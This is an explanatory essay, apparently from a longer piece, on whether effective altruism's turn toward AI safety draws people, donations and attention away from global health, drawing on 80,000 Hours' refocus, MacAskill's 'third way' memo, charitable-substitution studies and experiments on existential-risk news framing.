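Staff at 80,000 Hours saw its narrower focus on AI as less of a break with the past than some readers did, because the organisation had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem for years. They accepted that the change could lose them part of their traditional audience and might even reduce their influence on AI. But they thought a broad approach would misrepresent their beliefs and fail to reach new people. One critic worried that the organisation could lose credibility if AI progress levelled off, and suggested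 putting the AI work into a separate organisation.

Advisers' time is limited, just as donors' money is, so this took effort away from other causes. The number of workers global health lost is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many readers 80,000 Hours would have led into health careers and whether they find similar advice elsewhere.

### MacAskill's "third way"

MacAskill wrote his essay as a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders. He had met people who saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that could fade now that AI safety had its own institutions. Others wanted it to return to its original causes, global health and animal welfare. He proposed a "third way", in which effective altruism would take on the mission of making the transition to a world with AGI go well while continuing its work on existing causes.

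He means more by this than AI safety. His list of neglected problems includes the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power, the possible welfare and rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, and who governs outer space. He suggests some rough shares for work outside the established causes:

- 30% or more of what the movement teaches newcomers
- 15% of what its members mainly work on, rising to 30% or more, with at least half of members considering a move into these areas within a few years.

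He also suggests that about half of the movement's online debate should concern the transition to a world with AGI.

MacAskill doesn't say which causes should give up people to the new ones. If those people would otherwise have joined AI safety, global health loses nobody. This seems to be largely what he has in mind, because he argues that an extra person in one of the new fields generally does more good than one in technical safety research or safety governance. In online debate, more attention to AI leaves less for other topics unless total attention grows. MacAskill thinks it could, because he finds the movement's online discussion dull and expects new questions to bring good thinkers back.

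He also objects to treating AI as one cause among several, because he thinks predictions about AI should change how people work on everything else. Someone in global development could, for example, stay in that field but switch to studying how to make the AI transition benefit the world's poor as much as possible.

He admits that many of the new fields have few organisations to join, so most people interested in them will need to work on something else first. He also does not want everyone to follow him. He sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass people within ten years, and plans to reconsider his own focus after about five.

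### Leaving effective altruism for AI safety

MacAskill reports that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups at universities. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, an essay on the same trend, calls it a "tidal wave". It opens with a fictionalised account of a retreat for about 25 people, hosted by a former effective altruism group that has taken a neutral name. When a speaker describes taking a well-paid job to give money away, someone asks whether any charities actually work. The author would once have expected hard questions about which programmes work best.

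The essay warns that people who stop comparing causes may forget why they chose AI safety, though it doesn't oppose working on it. An organisation may study minor questions to win influence, hire people who care only about those questions, and never return to the risk that worried its founders. The author has met graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware that anyone feared extinction. One reader added that status may cause this, since effective altruists respect people for frugality and for reducing existential risk, but people in Washington win respect in other ways.

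In reply, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours said that people and organisations have always had to aim at intermediate goals on the way to doing good. She also wants her team to keep teaching ideas from effective altruism and introducing people to the community, because she thinks this is useful for AI work. MacAskill similarly lists about a dozen leading figures in AI safety who have at least some connection with effective altruism, and argues that the habit of looking for important problems that others have missed makes such people unusually valuable. If they are right, AI safety benefits from a movement that still talks about poor children, and would suffer if that movement shrank.

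When a student group closes, the biggest loss to global health could be the donations its members would have made. Suppose five of them would each have given a tenth of a $60,000 salary to bed nets. Together that is $30,000 a year, enough to save about six lives. An AI safety group that replaces the old group may attract twice as many students and never mention giving. But some of those students would not have joined the old group anyway, so they don't count as lost donors.

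Anecdotes can't show how common each case is, and surveys of the movement help only a little. In the 2019 survey of effective altruists that Rethink Priorities analysed, global poverty was the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose between broad groups of causes, the largest share, about 40%, chose the long-term future. The most involved respondents leaned further that way. These answers predate ChatGPT and come from people who chose to respond, so they are a poor guide to the present balance, though they show that the ranking can depend on how a survey groups the causes. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to learn whether AI safety draws them away from global health.

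### Does a new appeal take money from other charities?

Economists have better evidence on giving, because disasters create sudden needs that donors did not plan for. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) studied 327 deadly tornadoes in the United States between 2002 and 2017. Because tornadoes are hard to predict and usually damage a small area, they could take people in the same state who lived more than 20 miles from the tornado's path and compare their giving in years with and without a deadly tornado.

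Total giving rose by about $2.2 million for each death. If people had a fixed charity budget, the total would have stayed the same, because they would have given more to the victims and less to everyone else. The $2.2 million estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost nothing to more than $4 million, but it is evidence against a fixed budget. Deryugina and Marx also found no significant fall in the income of charities in the places where these donors lived. In an earlier draft, they could rule out a loss to those charities of more than 16% of the new giving.

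Other charities may still have lost donations. A net increase of $2.2 million could mean $3 million more for tornado victims and $0.8 million less for causes elsewhere. Deryugina and Marx could not test for losses at charities outside the state, which would include most of those that buy bed nets. Their tax data also cover only households that itemise their deductions. These are about 30% of households but make about 84% of individual donations, so the results are more representative of donated money than of donors.

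Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, used data that showed which charities received the money. The data covered 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities, made between 2009 and 2014 by 107,559 people in Britain who held special accounts for charitable giving. The Disasters Emergency Committee, a group of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals in that period, and Scharf and colleagues tracked donations for 20 weeks after each one.

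| Change from normal weekly giving | First 5 weeks | All 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The committee and its 13 members | +381% | +71% |
| All other charities | +10% | about 0 |
| Total | – | almost +7% |

Other charities gained at first, then lost about as much as they had gained. If the appeals had taken all their money from other charities, those charities would have ended up 4.5% down, and Scharf and colleagues can rule out a fall that large. But health charities lost about 5% over the 20 weeks. The classification puts international relief and development in a separate category, so this isn't direct evidence about malaria programmes, but it does show that an appeal can raise total giving while reducing donations to a particular cause.

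Charity telethons are a closer parallel to fundraising for malaria or AI safety than disaster appeals are, because they raise money for continuing needs. Scharf and colleagues found that two annual telethons raised donations to other charities as well as their own, and found no later fall in donations.

It is unclear why other charities gain at all. In the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), an interview about the research, Smith suggested that an appeal reminds people to give in general. But the 2017 paper had rejected that explanation, because people who never gave to the disaster appeals did not increase their giving to other charities. If reminders work on everyone, publicity for AI safety might help malaria charities. If only people who respond to an appeal give more elsewhere, someone who reads about AI risk and gives nothing will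 not give more to malaria charities.

Other research does find substitution. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues report in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8%. Six weeks may be too short to tell whether the political donations were lost or only delayed, since the British charities' gains reversed after five weeks. In many laboratory experiments, people give less to one charity when they can also give to another. Deryugina and Marx quote a review that calls the evidence "decidedly mixed".

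### Donors with a fixed pledge

These studies all measure whether people gave more than usual. Many effective altruists have already decided how much to give, often a tenth of their income. If a donor treats that amount as a limit, every dollar she gives to AI safety is a dollar less for other causes, and the tornado results don't apply to her. If she treats it as a minimum, she may give more when a second cause appeals to her.

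The British accounts come closest to this situation. Just over half of their holders are in the top tenth of British donors, and holders can't withdraw money once they have paid it in. A donor who pays in £10 a month and never adds anything extra has a fixed budget in the long run, even if she empties the account after an earthquake. For her, some of the "lift" over 20 weeks could be money that other charities would have received a year or two later. Scharf and colleagues found that donations returned to the same level after each appeal, which suggests that many donors topped up their accounts or had money to spare. Someone who already gives a tenth of her income may be less able to add extra money.

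The total that pledgers give as a group can change when people join or leave. Suppose 100 people each give $6,000 a year to bed nets, and 20 of them switch to AI safety because they find the case for it persuasive. Nets lose $120,000 a year, enough to save about 24 people. If AI safety also attracts newcomers who pledge $6,000 a year and give a tenth of it to nets, 200 of them would make up the loss. We can't tell from the studies of disasters or telethons whether AI safety has attracted that many.

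### Buying satisfaction and impact separately

In a 2009 essay, the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky advised donors to stop expecting one gift to meet all their needs. Holding a door for someone can feel better than posting a cheque, even if the cheque does far more good. He therefore recommended buying "fuzzies" (warm feelings) separately from "utilons" (units of good). A donor might help one person in trouble whom she can meet, then choose where to send her main donation by calculation alone.

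This advice could reduce how much impact donors lose when they split gifts for the warm glow, as many of Null's donors did. A donor with $5,000 who believes alignment does more good, but also wants to know she has helped a child, could give $500 to nets and $4,500 to alignment. She would lose less impact than if she divided the money equally.

A supporter of global health may object that nets don't belong in the first category, since she thinks the calculation recommends them. The warm feeling may also weaken the motive to give. Scharf and colleagues explain their results with a model in which the satisfaction of giving to a disaster appeal partly replaces the satisfaction of giving to other charities. If that is right, someone who has just enjoyed helping a neighbour may give less to a distant cause. Deciding the size of the main gift in advance, as pledgers do, guards against this.

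### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Critics of AI safety often say that it takes attention from other fields, and attention is harder to measure than money. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk, discusses a 2023 Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has said that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The same article says that the usual lists of immediate harms overlook much of what AI may do to the global South, and that wealthy people who worry about future suffering can remain "ignorant of actual suffering".

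Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as an existential threat makes people less concerned about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

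Participants then rated outcomes such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
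| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The stories made people more worried about existential risk, but not consistently less worried about immediate harms. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The only result that suggests distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it did not recur in the larger third study.

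*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the charge of distraction is untrue. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, whereas a person who follows the news may see such stories for years. Participants could also rate every harm highly, because their rating of one did not limit their rating of another. A harder test would make people divide a fixed sum of money or an hour of reading time. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded more modestly that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

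The experiments concern AI's own harms, not child mortality. Someone who reads that AI may end the world could easily think next of deepfakes or lost jobs, which also involve AI, but is unlikely to be reminded of malaria. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how important they found other social issues, but their article concentrates on AI. To test for a trade-off with global health, researchers could show people the same headlines and then offer them real money to keep or give to a malaria charity.

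### Agendas and institutions

Even if individuals can worry about several things at once, institutions may have to choose. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments count against the claim that concern about existential risk distracts individuals, but leave open whether it diverts agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

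Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out how critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's current harms. The critics argue that it increases hype and investment in AI, gives technology executives a leading role in policy debates, lets companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. In 2024, California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew as fears of extinction spread.

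One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though readers can check the paper's examples. The examples show that governments did not ignore present harms. But as with Coefficient Giving's budget, one field may have lost something to the other even though both grew. Without the talk of extinction, California might have passed more laws on deepfakes, or it might have given AI less attention overall. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. A regulator who worries mainly about bias may want companies to clean their training data, while one who worries about extinction may think this achieves little.

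Child mortality and AI mostly fall to different institutions. A committee that holds an extra hearing on superintelligence is more likely to drop one on online privacy than one on malaria, and the officials who manage aid budgets rarely write AI law. The two causes compete more directly for attention inside effective altruism, where they share forums, conferences and podcasts. If 80,000 Hours interviews an AI researcher instead of someone who runs vaccination campaigns, global health loses an hour of its listeners' attention, even if they care no less about children.
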